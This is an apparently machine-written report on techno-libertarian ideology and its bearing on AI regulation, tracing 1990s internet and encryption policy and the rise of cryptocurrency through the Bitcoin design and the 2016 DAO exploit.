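# Techno-libertarian ideology and Silicon Valley's resistance to AI safety regulation

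## What techno-libertarians believe about technology and the state

Techno-libertarianism is the view that digital technology disperses power and works best with little government. It grew up in the United States alongside the early internet, and its adherents have since applied it to cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. Scholars often call it cyberlibertarianism, and so do some adherents, including the American policy analysts Thierer and Szoka (2009). They gave "Hands Off the Internet!" as a motto and defined internet freedom as freedom from state action. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Cyberlibertarianism*, a book by the late professor of English David Golumbia, who was a critic of the ideology, he described it as the conviction that computing "is or should be beyond the oversight" of elected governments.

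Techno-libertarians believe both that governments cannot regulate the internet and that they should not. These beliefs are in tension, because if governments cannot regulate the internet, it hardly matters whether they should. Thierer and Szoka made both points about online gambling, arguing that people should be free to spend their money as they like and that the internet probably makes gambling impossible to shut down anyway. One way to reconcile the two beliefs is to argue that a rule can fail to stop determined people and still burden everyone who obeys it.

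Techno-libertarians claim that networked computing spreads power, that governments know too little and move too slowly to regulate it well, and that regulation ends up serving established firms. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, so it makes sense to test them separately. The communications theorist Ithiel de Sola Pool made all three in his 1983 book *Technologies of Freedom*. He took hope from the low cost and "distributed intelligence" of electronic communication, worried that policymakers lacked technical understanding, and held that the law itself preserves most monopolies. The passages appear in *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30* (2013), a tribute on Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose writers share this outlook. Pool still accepted that the state might require telephone and data carriers to connect with one another, and he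 wanted enforcement "after the fact, not by prior restraint".

### Whether computing spreads power

Techno-libertarians reason that a television station needs capital and a licence, so a few owners, and the officials who license them, have a large say in what the public sees. With a cheap computer on an open network, people can publish without much capital or a licence. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, the British critics who named this outlook "The Californian Ideology", summed up its promise as technologies that "radically reduce the power of the nation state" (quoted in Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, 2023).

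Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler's *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power* (2016) concluded that the internet's original design did decentralize power, but that smartphones, cloud computing and mass data collection later created new points of control. In March 2000, for example, two AOL employees released Gnutella, a program for sharing files directly between users' computers. AOL tried to withdraw it a day later but could not, because the source code was already out under a licence that let anyone copy and develop it. In February 2014, by contrast, Apple rejected a game mocking the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un from its app store, and iPhone owners had no other ordinary way to install it. On this account, whether technology disperses power depends on choices about design, licensing and ownership, which people can reverse. Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarians’ Digital Deletion of the Left*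 (2013), published in Jacobin, asked why the political left had grown so weak while digital technology spread, if that technology gives power to the people. That is weaker evidence, since much besides the internet changed in those decades.

AI can be harder to reconcile with libertarianism. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Staff of the California State Assembly, analysing a 2025 bill, noted that developers of these models use an extraordinary amount of computing power, which few organisations can afford. The investor Peter Thiel, himself a libertarian, said in a talk that "If crypto is libertarian, then AI is communist", because AI is centralized (Mind Matters, *Peter Thiel at COSM*, 2021).

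There is evidence on the other side too. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which the developer cannot recall. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. So the ability to use strong models spreads quickly, even though few organizations can build them. People who download an open-weight model gain a good deal of independence, but they still depend on what well-funded companies choose to release.

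### What officials can know

The claim about ignorance comes from an argument against central economic planning. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much useful knowledge concerns "particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or which ship has an empty hold. No central office can gather this knowledge, partly because officials must group unlike things together to compile statistics. Prices coordinate people's decisions instead. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize on it without knowing what caused the shortage.

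Hayek allowed an exception that matters for AI. He wrote that a body of suitably chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts. Whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen looks more like a scientific question than a question of where to find spare machinery. Much of the relevant knowledge is also held by a handful of labs rather than scattered among millions of people. Officials may well know less than a lab's engineers, but the public cannot learn from prices what those engineers have discovered about a danger. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against a state that tries to plan which AI products people get than against one that asks a lab to disclose its test results.

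Adam Thierer turned the general suspicion of officials into a policy rule called permissionless innovation, under which people may build and release new technology without prior approval and society deals with harms afterwards. The opposing precautionary principle holds that developers should show that a possibly very harmful activity is safe before it goes ahead. The main example in *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) is the internet. Until 1989 its operators prohibited commercial use, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal. After the restrictions ended, inventors created online shops, search engines and social networks without asking permission. While the ban lasted, hardly anyone could see what was being lost, because the businesses it prevented did not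 exist.

This is a strong example for the internet, but weaker evidence about a technology whose failures might be of a different size. Thierer did allow for that case. He wrote that innovation should continue unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention "will bring serious harm to society". Elsewhere in the same book he asked for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". Much of the AI dispute concerns harms that might meet the first standard but not the second. A catastrophe that has not happened is hypothetical by definition, so the second standard excludes every precaution against it, while the first leaves room for argument about the evidence.

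The precautionary principle is no better defined than permissionless innovation. A critic writing for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, said it commonly means government action against "even conjectural threats", but that no definition is widely accepted. Thierer conceded in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) that both principles are imprecise and that people disagree about what counts as technological harm.

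His position on AI is also milder than the slogans suggest. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) preferred America's "try-first" approach to Europe's "regulate-first" one, and argued that US state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge AI safety. He recommended that two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within it, oversee the safety of frontier models. If he is right, the lack of knowledge is a problem with particular governments, and a better-equipped one could overcome it.

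### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the firms they govern, often by keeping out competitors. The classic source is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Cash subsidies attract new firms that share the money, so established firms prefer that the state use its power to shut newcomers out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Railroads wanted states to limit the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

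Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, and a commentator in ProMarket picked his most famous sentence as the prime example of overclaiming. Stigler's own figures show that regulation does not always favour the biggest firm. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%, because small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market.

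*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes a milder version of the argument, proposed by the economist Sam Peltzman. Rules can do good on balance and still favor large firms. Requirements that companies prove new drugs safe and effective impose costs that large firms handle far better than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell. This version applies most easily to AI, and Thierer quoted to Congress the maxim that "paperwork favors the powerful".

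That does not prove that a rule is not worth having, or that big firms wrote it. Legislators can also exempt small companies. Opponents of regulation also tend to overlook an implication of Stigler's reasoning, which is that if industries often get what they want from the state, an industry that wants no rules may get that too.

### The case for oversight

In the AI debates, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death, very large damage or a loss of human control, through misuse or by its own actions. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) limits the term to a "foreseeable and material risk", which is much narrower than the conjectural threats the Hoover critic refers to. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts differ widely on how likely a loss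 of control is. But supporters of oversight do not need the probability to be high, because their case rests mainly on incentives.

A company does not bear the full cost of a catastrophe. If releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected cost to society is $1 billion. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and it would still expect to profit from a release that earns it $100 million.

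Competition makes this worse. A lab that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes companies facing this trade-off between releasing quickly and testing thoroughly. A rule that applied to every lab would let them all wait at the same time.

The remaining argument against permissionless innovation is that it relies on society's ability to repair harm afterwards. That is reasonable for a taxi app, but nobody can compensate the dead or recall an open-weight model after someone finds a dangerous use for it. Scientists also consider the safeguards on such models especially easy to bypass, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. For this reason *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that developers should release weights in tiers, according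 to how much safety they have demonstrated, instead of treating openness as a goal in itself.

Private caution may fall short for these reasons, but a government would not necessarily do better. A regulator can misjudge a danger or come under the labs' influence, and officials who decide which models the public may use hold a great deal of power. Techno-libertarians emphasize this last objection most, and supporters of oversight need to answer it.

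### Who "Silicon Valley" is

People in Silicon Valley share some habits of mind, but their interests differ. Venture investors buy stakes in many young companies and make most of their money from the few that become very large, so a rule that raises startup costs hurts their whole portfolio. Frontier labs can afford lawyers and safety reports and may gain if a rule deters smaller rivals, but a rule that delays their own releases hurts them directly. Makers of open-weight models worry most about liability for what strangers do with a model after downloading it. These groups overlap, since an investor may own part of a frontier lab, and Google has released both closed and open-weight models.

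Tech employees are harder to classify ideologically. Many own shares in their companies, yet during the first Trump administration workers staged walkouts and made their employers drop surveillance, military and immigration contracts. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, contrasts them with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who was dismayed when staff at companies he had invested in questioned the effects of their products.

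Some people who oppose the same rules are civil libertarians, not techno-libertarians. Civil libertarians defend speech, privacy and other personal rights against any authority, and need not take a view on economic regulation. Thierer and Szoka, by contrast, draw no distinction between social and economic freedom. They called rules that force network operators to open their lines to others "infrastructure socialism", and preferred industry self-regulation to privacy law. A civil libertarian could favour both open-access rules and privacy law. In practice, the two groups can be hard to tell apart. Golumbia charged that campaigners use the language of digital rights to block regulation on behalf of business, and named the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as an example.

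A company can oppose regulation without being libertarian. It may fight one rule because it is expensive and then welcome the next because it hurts a competitor. A consistent techno-libertarian would oppose both. Technology Liberation Front's *Avoiding Silicon Valley's 'Suicidal Impulse'* (2013), for example, criticises "tech cronyism", the industry's cosiness with government. How people respond to favours from the state is therefore better evidence of their beliefs than what they say about rules that would cost them money.

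Eight disputes between the 1990s and 2026 tested these beliefs. For each, this report describes the proposed rule, who opposed it, and what they stood to lose. It covers whether they argued that the technology spreads power, that officials could not regulate it competently, that the rule would entrench incumbents, or something else, such as the need to stay ahead of China. It also covers whether the technology did disperse power and what became of the rule.

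## Internet policy in the 1990s

In 1993 the US government paid for the internet's main long-distance backbone and wanted to choose the encryption in Americans' telephones. By January 2000 it had given up both roles, and its official policy was that companies should lead and governments should mostly keep out. Techno-libertarians supplied the most quotable arguments for this outcome, but computer companies, civil liberties groups, judges and officials with their own reasons did much to bring it about.

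### The Magna Carta and the Declaration

In August 1994 the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank where Thierer and Szoka later worked, published *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994). Most of its ideas came from the newsletter publisher Esther Dyson, the writer George Gilder, the futurist Alvin Toffler, and George Keyworth, who had been Ronald Reagan's science adviser. It divided history into three waves, in which wealth comes first from land, then from mass industry and finally from knowledge. Dyson and colleagues argued that in the industrial wave, knowledge was scarce and production standardized, so it could make sense for large bureaucracies to make decisions for other people. Computers had since cut the cost of variety to almost nothing, they argued, and the complexity of the new society was "too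 great for any centrally planned bureaucracy to manage". Hayek had made a similar case against central planning in any period, whereas Dyson and colleagues argued that central control had become obsolete even if it had once worked.

"Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" (1994) predicted that government would shrink by perhaps half and called for deregulating telecommunications and computing. It objected to the phrase "information superhighway" because the phrase suggested government ownership. Yet it also called for "a level of government activity not seen since the New Deal", much of it to define property rights online and to replace price regulation with antitrust law. It also urged regulators to let telephone and cable companies join their lines into one national network. It argued that when capacity is scarce, whoever owns a line has to choose what it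 carries, so pooling the lines would give everyone room to publish. That may be right, but the proposal is surprising in a paper that favored spreading power, because many of those companies were local monopolies that would have benefited.

John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in Davos on February 8, 1996, the day Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. One part of the act, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to send indecent material over any part of the internet that minors could reach. Barlow (1996) told the world's governments to leave the internet alone. In a single sentence, he claimed that they had "no moral right to rule us" and no means of enforcement that users needed to fear. He based the moral claim on the principle that just government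 rests on consent, which internet users had never given. He based the factual claim on the view that law works on bodies and property, and cyberspace contains neither.

These claims are independent, since a government can have the right to make a law it cannot enforce, or the power to enforce a law it has no right to make. The moral claim is weak for Americans, who had elected the Congress that passed the act. It is stronger for foreigners, who had no vote on American rules that might shape what they could read. Barlow's own text weakens the factual claim. He allowed that users would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies", which would let governments punish them for what they did online. In the email he sent out with the Declaration, he also complained that swearing online now carried a $250,000 fine, which would hardly matter if nobody could collect it.

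### The Clipper chip and encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments kept the best methods largely to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and on April 16, 1993 the White House proposed an alternative called the Clipper chip.

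The Clipper chip would protect a call against everyone except the government. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each keep half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Companies did not have to use the chip, but they had reason to feel pressured. Blaze (2011), who was a researcher at AT&T at the time, recalled the episode in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. US law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed an arms licence to export it, and the government indicated that it would not license encryption it could not break. Companies could freely export products with key escrow. The government also promised AT&T a large order, and AT&T recalled its original device and sold one with Clipper inside.

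The Clipper chip had little support outside the government. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption at the think tank New America, reports that only two of the 320 public comments the government received were favorable. Critics included a trade association of 26 large computer companies, including AT&T, as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the cypherpunks, programmers who saw cryptography as a defense against the state. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed the plan. Some objected to trusting the government with the keys, others to an expensive chip with a single supplier. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose encryption to which the government held the keys when so many alternatives were on sale.

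In 1994, Blaze found a flaw that let people use Clipper's encryption without giving the government access. By July the administration was backing away, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). Officials spent the next three years proposing versions in which private agents would hold the keys, and offered looser export rules to companies that agreed, but few did.

In 1994 US export rules barred most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, a length that the National Security Agency could crack. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made weaker versions for foreign customers, and firms that could not afford two versions sometimes sold the weak one at home as well. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and found the products about as good as American ones. An industry-friendly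 forecast put American losses at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, a range wide enough to treat with caution. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, sponsored a bill to relax the rules. In September 1999 the White House gave way and announced that it would end nearly all controls on retail encryption, and the change took effect the following January.

Three people had meanwhile gone to court, arguing that computer code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is censorship in advance, which American law calls prior restraint. The State Department had told one of them, the engineer Phil Karn, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook, but that a disk containing the source code printed in the book fell under strict export controls. A judge dismissed his case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a doctoral student,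 won in a federal district court in California, which ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unlawful. On appeal, Fletcher (1999), writing for two of the three judges in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice et al*, found that the rules burdened scientific expression and gave officials "boundless discretion" with too few procedural safeguards.

That opinion stood for less than five months. On September 30, two weeks after the White House announcement, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew it so that a larger bench could rehear the case. The following year another appeals court held, in the law professor Peter Junger's case, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the question of the export rules back to the lower court. According to *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*,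 an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of First Amendment law, the 1997 district ruling is still the leading case on encryption. Court decisions therefore support the slogan that code is speech, but they are fewer and less final than its users tend to suggest. Congress never voted on a cryptography bill in the 1990s, Blaze noted, and the relaxation of the export rules came entirely from the executive branch.

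The encryption dispute fits the techno-libertarian account better than any other in this decade. Officials misjudged the technology, foreign suppliers undercut the export controls, and the government gave up. But while the controls lasted, they discouraged companies from building in strong encryption, just as engineers were laying the foundations of the web. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force some phones and websites to use the old export-grade keys, which by then could be cracked in hours. The policy mostly harmed ordinary users, as critics of futile rules would expect.

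### The Decency Act and Section 230

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology and others challenged the Communications Decency Act, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down its ban on indecent material as a violation of the First Amendment. The Court had long let Congress regulate broadcasting more tightly than print, partly because frequencies are scarce. The justices found no such scarcity online, and held that in protecting children the act suppressed much that adults had a right to say and read. Barlow, who denied that the government had sovereignty over cyberspace, got the result he wanted from its courts.

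Section 230 was one part of the act that survived. In 1995 a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards and so acted like a publisher. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed that reason by forbidding courts to treat a website as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts there. It also protects a site that removes material in good faith. Someone defamed by a post can still sue its author, but generally not the site. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property. *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), a chapter in an online history of computing, calls it "the most important piece of the entire bill" for the internet's future because it protects both giants such as Facebook and tiny hobby boards.

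Section 230 is a federal statute that cancels a remedy people would otherwise have had in state courts, though people often see it as an example of government leaving the internet alone. It fits poorly with permissionless innovation, which leaves society to deal with harms afterwards, because lawsuits are one of the main ways to do that. Defenders reply that without the immunity, sites would delete anything risky or stop hosting the public's words altogether. That is a serious argument for the law as a well-chosen government intervention. Barlow denounced the whole act, which included Section 230, on the day it passed.

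### Why the White House changed its mind

In December 1992 Vice President-elect Al Gore told an economic conference that the federal government should build new high-capacity networks and then pass them to private industry. In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner had written with help from Gore's staff. It had five principles:

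1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where governments must act, they should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple.
4. They should recognize the internet's unique qualities, and should not assume that rules for telephones and television fit it.
5. They should make commerce easy on a global basis, under principles that do not change at each border.

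One of Magaziner's reasons was that technology changes so fast that rules "are likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". Another was that foreign governments were already considering taxes, licensing and limits on content, and the White House wanted to stop such measures "before they take root". It asked for a worldwide ban on internet tariffs quickly, before interest groups formed to defend them. By Stigler's logic, if an industry comes to depend on a rule that protects it, the best time to oppose the rule is before anyone benefits from it.

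The usual explanation for the reversal is that the web grew too fast for the plan. Simon, a former IBM executive writing a year after the Framework, denied in *Present at the Creation* (1998) that Clinton and Gore had undergone a political conversion. Marc Andreessen, a student at the University of Illinois, had released the Mosaic browser in 1993. By 1994, commerce and entertainment were spreading across a network meant for researchers, faster than any federal program could have kept up with.

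The reversal was also smaller than it looks. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, Gore never wanted a permanent federal network, despite his highway metaphor. He expected companies to build the network under rules that guaranteed competition, open access for every service provider and affordable service for the poor. Even in his 1992 remark, he described the government handing the network over. The larger change by 1997 was that the government asked less of companies in return. Both parties favored deregulation, and after Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, strong rules on universal service had no chance.

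By then Stephen Wolff, the official in charge of the National Science Foundation's backbone, had also been privatizing the network for years. He thought it improper for government to compete with viable businesses. The rules limited traffic to research and scholarship, but Wolff read them generously. He let the telephone company MCI connect its commercial email, arguing that researchers might want to write to its customers, and he encouraged regional networks to sell access over wires that the government subsidized. When a venture of IBM and MCI gained a near-monopoly on the backbone and tried to charge rivals for connection, the rivals built their own exchange, and the internet risked splitting into separate networks. Wolff's agency then contracted for four exchange points under separate operators, so that no single company would control them, and shut down its own backbone on April 30,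 1995. The opening of the internet to business, Thierer's favorite example of permissionless innovation, was partly the work of a civil servant who also designed some of the competition.

Self-regulation also helped the administration politically. Voters were complaining about pornography and lost privacy, and Simon observed that the administration was shifting political pressure onto chief executives such as Bill Gates. Companies hesitated at first, but the Framework had warned that government might step in if industry failed to protect privacy, and 39 companies and 12 trade associations formed the Online Privacy Alliance. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, has praised Clinton's officials for their humility in not trying to steer the internet. But in a 1995 passage reproduced by Elon University, Lewis Branscomb, a Harvard science policy expert, warned that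 public-interest uses of the network would not appear if government left the initiative to commercial firms.

The Framework made exceptions to its hands-off approach. It promoted encryption with key recovery, a descendant of the Clipper chip that the FBI wanted, and called for strong international copyright treaties, which helped film, music and software companies. Techno-libertarians disagreed with both. Dyson and colleagues thought the market might already be making much copyright unnecessary, and Barlow accused the old information industries of trying to "own speech itself". Companies that wanted the government to stay out of commerce but enforce copyright were following their commercial interests, which conflicted with techno-libertarian views on this question.

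### Who paid for the internet

Barlow told governments that they had not created the wealth of cyberspace and could not build cyberspace like "a public construction project", since it was "an act of nature". The best-known critique of this view, *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995), was published before he wrote. Barbrook and Cameron described a mixture of hippie individualism and free-market economics in *Wired* magazine. They pointed out that public money had paid for the internet and much of computing, and that defence contracts had supported the Californian electronics industry for decades. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, they added, the state's libertarian capitalists willingly joined a government-sponsored cartel.

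Barbrook and Cameron's main counterexample was Minitel, a French network of the 1980s. The state telephone company gave away terminals, which created enough users for private and community services to find customers. Minitel is good evidence that a government can start a network, but much weaker evidence about who should run one later. Wolff also believed in public money at the start. In *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider 2023), an interview nearly three decades later, Barbrook conceded that getting Europe's national telephone monopolies to extend Minitel together would have been very hard. He also said that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's course to do research in California, so their portrait of its ideology came largely from books and magazines. These admissions do not weaken the point about funding. Christopher Brooks and Kenneth Mack, who introduce Barlow's text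 for the National Constitution Center, report that interest in it faded as critics showed that he was wrong about the internet's origins.

In the 1997 essay that gave cyberlibertarianism its name, the political theorist Langdon Winner thought that enthusiasts were vague about power and distribution. He asked whether the democratization they promised would help everyone or "just those who own the latest equipment", and who would get to decide (quoted in Fernhout, 2010, *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, a post to an online discussion group). Computers were getting cheaper every year, which answers the first question. The second is harder, because owning a computer gives a person no say in the rules of the services that everyone comes to use.

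### Whether the predictions came true

Barlow's prediction about enforcement failed in most areas outside encryption. Simon reported in 1998 that Singapore censored online material and registered website operators, and that China wanted something like a giant private network with state-filtered content. China later built roughly that. Democracies found other methods. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said this was technically impossible, but experts told the court that the company could identify most French visitors, and within months Yahoo had banned such items from its auctions. The court could put pressure on one company with a French subsidiary instead of policing millions of users.

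The example suggests that the predictions about enforcement and about the spread of power depend on each other. Many small, scattered services would have protected users from the state because they are hard to govern. Enforcement became easier as use concentrated in a few large services, since a government then had only a few companies to threaten or persuade.

The record on dispersal is mixed. Almost anyone can now publish to the world, a large change from the era of the television licence, but most people do so through a few companies. *Internet Ascendant* describes what happened to the physical lines. The 1996 act required the regional telephone companies to lease their lines to competitors, who could then offer their own fast internet access. The incumbents fought the rules in court, and from 2001 Michael Powell, the new chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, stopped defending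 them because he expected cable, telephone and wireless networks to compete. For a short time around 2000, customers could buy fast access from an outside firm over their local company's lines. After that the requirement had effectively ended. A techno-libertarian can answer that governments created the telephone monopolies, which is largely right, but dropping a rule that opens an existing monopoly to competitors does not end the monopoly.

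According to *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, the public forum that Barbrook and Cameron had called the "electronic agora" became a set of largely unregulated social media platforms. The publisher's abstract for *The Internet Revolution*, a later reissue of their essay, presents both the corporate takeover of the internet and the NSA's mass surveillance as vindication. The corporate takeover fits their critique, but the surveillance is an odd vindication for two critics who wanted more state direction of the network. On this point, Barlow's distrust of governments has held up better than his confidence that they were powerless.

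### What opponents of AI rules took from the 1990s

Barbrook told Schneider that the Californian ideology reproduces itself whenever a new technology such as cryptocurrency or AI appears. Many of its arguments have returned in disputes over AI law, and the history of the 1990s supports some of them more than others.

- Publishing code is speech, so the state may not require a licence for it. Opponents of AI rules extend this to the weights of open-weight models. The courts in the 1990s were thinking of source code, which programmers read and discuss. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads in that way, so it is uncertain how far the rulings carry over.
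- If Americans may not sell something, foreigners will. This was true of encryption by 1999. Whether it is true of the most capable AI models depends on how quickly foreign developers can match them, since building one takes far more money than writing an encryption program.
- Officials do not understand the technology. Clipper's flaw is good evidence for this, though the critic who found it needed help from the NSA, which lent him the hardware.
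- Law moves too slowly, so industry should regulate itself first. The privacy codes of 1998 came into being because the government was openly considering rules, which makes them poor evidence for self-regulation without a threat behind it.
- It is best to block rules early, before they spread from one government to the next. In 1997 the worry was about foreign tariffs and state taxes. For AI it is mostly about state laws, and the proposed remedy is preemption, in which federal law overrides them.
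- The maker of a tool should not answer for what strangers do with it. Section 230 protects a site that carries other people's words. An AI model composes its own, so the case for the same immunity has to be made afresh.

All of these draw on the success of the internet, which its admirers credit to the light regulation of the Clinton years. But the boom that Simon described was under way by 1994, three years before the Framework, on a network that the government was still paying for. The policy may well have helped the boom continue, and heavy regulation might have stifled it, but there was no second American internet under stricter rules for comparison.

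## Cryptocurrency, from stateless money to campaign money

After the White House relaxed export controls on encryption in January 2000, people could encrypt their messages more or less freely. The cypherpunks, the programmers who had fought the Clipper chip, also wanted money that no government could trace, tax or print. Cryptocurrency, digital money that runs on a shared network without a central bank, is the clearest attempt to build techno-libertarian beliefs into a technology. By 2024 the companies that sold and traded cryptocurrency were among the largest corporate spenders in American elections, and they wanted Congress to pass laws about it.

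### What the cypherpunks wanted

Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992) in 1988 and read it aloud at the group's founding meeting in September 1992. He predicted that people would soon do business without learning each other's legal names, over networks that nobody could trace, and that governments would then lose much of their power to tax and regulate. May expected governments to object that drug dealers, tax evaders and spies would benefit, and he conceded that "many of these concerns will be valid". He also foresaw anonymous markets for assassinations. His only answer was that "this will not halt the spread of crypto anarchy".

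May relied almost entirely on the claim that governments cannot regulate the technology, and hardly argued that they should not. Even if he was right, that was no reason to help build the technology. In 1993 he told the Extropians, a circle of libertarian futurists, that some of them expected strong cryptography to make state power decline, "perhaps even collapse fairly abruptly".

Eric Hughes, another founder, had a milder aim. He defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world" in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (Hughes, 1993). In a passage that Elon University reproduces, he listed electronic money among the tools the group was building and added that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". That claim is easier to test than May's because it depends on how dispersed a system is.

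### How Bitcoin removes the bank

Anyone can copy a digital file, so a digital coin needs some way to stop its owner from spending it twice. Banks do this by keeping the accounts. In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum designed electronic cash that hid who was paying whom, but it still needed a bank to check for double spending, and his company went bankrupt in 1998. In October 2008, weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a design that did without the bank. Hackcurio's *cypherpunks write code* places Nakamoto among those who put the cypherpunks' ideas into practice. Bitcoin works roughly like this:

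1. Each user has two linked keys. The public key serves as an account number, and the private key signs payments, so only someone who holds it can spend the coins.
2. To pay someone, the user signs a message transferring the coins and sends it to the network. Thousands of computers hold a full record of past payments, and they reject a message that spends coins the sender does not have.
3. Computers called miners gather recent payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle about it. They can solve it only by guessing, and the software adjusts the difficulty so that one of them succeeds about every ten minutes.
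4. The winner sends the block to everyone else, who can check the solution almost instantly. As a reward, the winner collects newly created coins and fees.
5. Each block contains a fingerprint of the one before. Anyone who alters an old payment must therefore solve the puzzle again for that block and all later ones, while everyone else keeps adding to the original chain. Users accept the chain that took the most work.

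Nakamoto calculated how hard it is to cheat. Suppose an attacker controls a share *q* of the computing power, everyone else controls *p* = 1 − *q*, and the attacker's version of the record is *z* blocks behind. If *q* is smaller than *p*, the chance of ever catching up is (*q*/*p*)^*z*. An attacker with 10% of the power who is six blocks behind has a chance of (1/9)^6, or about two in a million. An attacker with more than half will eventually succeed. Users therefore need not trust any particular miner, only that no group controls a majority.

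The design also sets a monetary policy by limiting the total to 21 million coins, so no official can create more in a crisis. Nakamoto put a newspaper headline about a second bailout for British banks into the first block.

Bitcoin's network survived a 2021 ban on mining in China, which until then had hosted more mining than any other country. The network's total computing power fell by about half and recovered within months when miners moved abroad, as Hughes would have predicted. However, miners also pool their computers to steady their income, and in June 2014 a single pool briefly reached about half of the total power. May's prediction about anonymity has held up less well. The record of payments is public, so an investigator who links one account to a person can often trace the money. In 2022 American agents seized bitcoin then worth about $3.6 billion that a hacker had stolen six years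 earlier.

### The DAO

Ethereum, which began in 2015, extended the idea from payments to programs. Its users can store programs called "smart contracts" on the shared record, and the network runs them exactly as written. In spring 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of its currency, ether, into the DAO ("decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund with no managers. Investors would vote on projects, and the code would pay out the money. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any description of it in words.

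On June 17, 2016, someone exploited a flaw in the code. When an investor withdrew money, the program sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker's program requested another withdrawal each time a payment arrived, before the balance had changed, and so collected the same money repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in a message that this was legitimate because the code allowed it.

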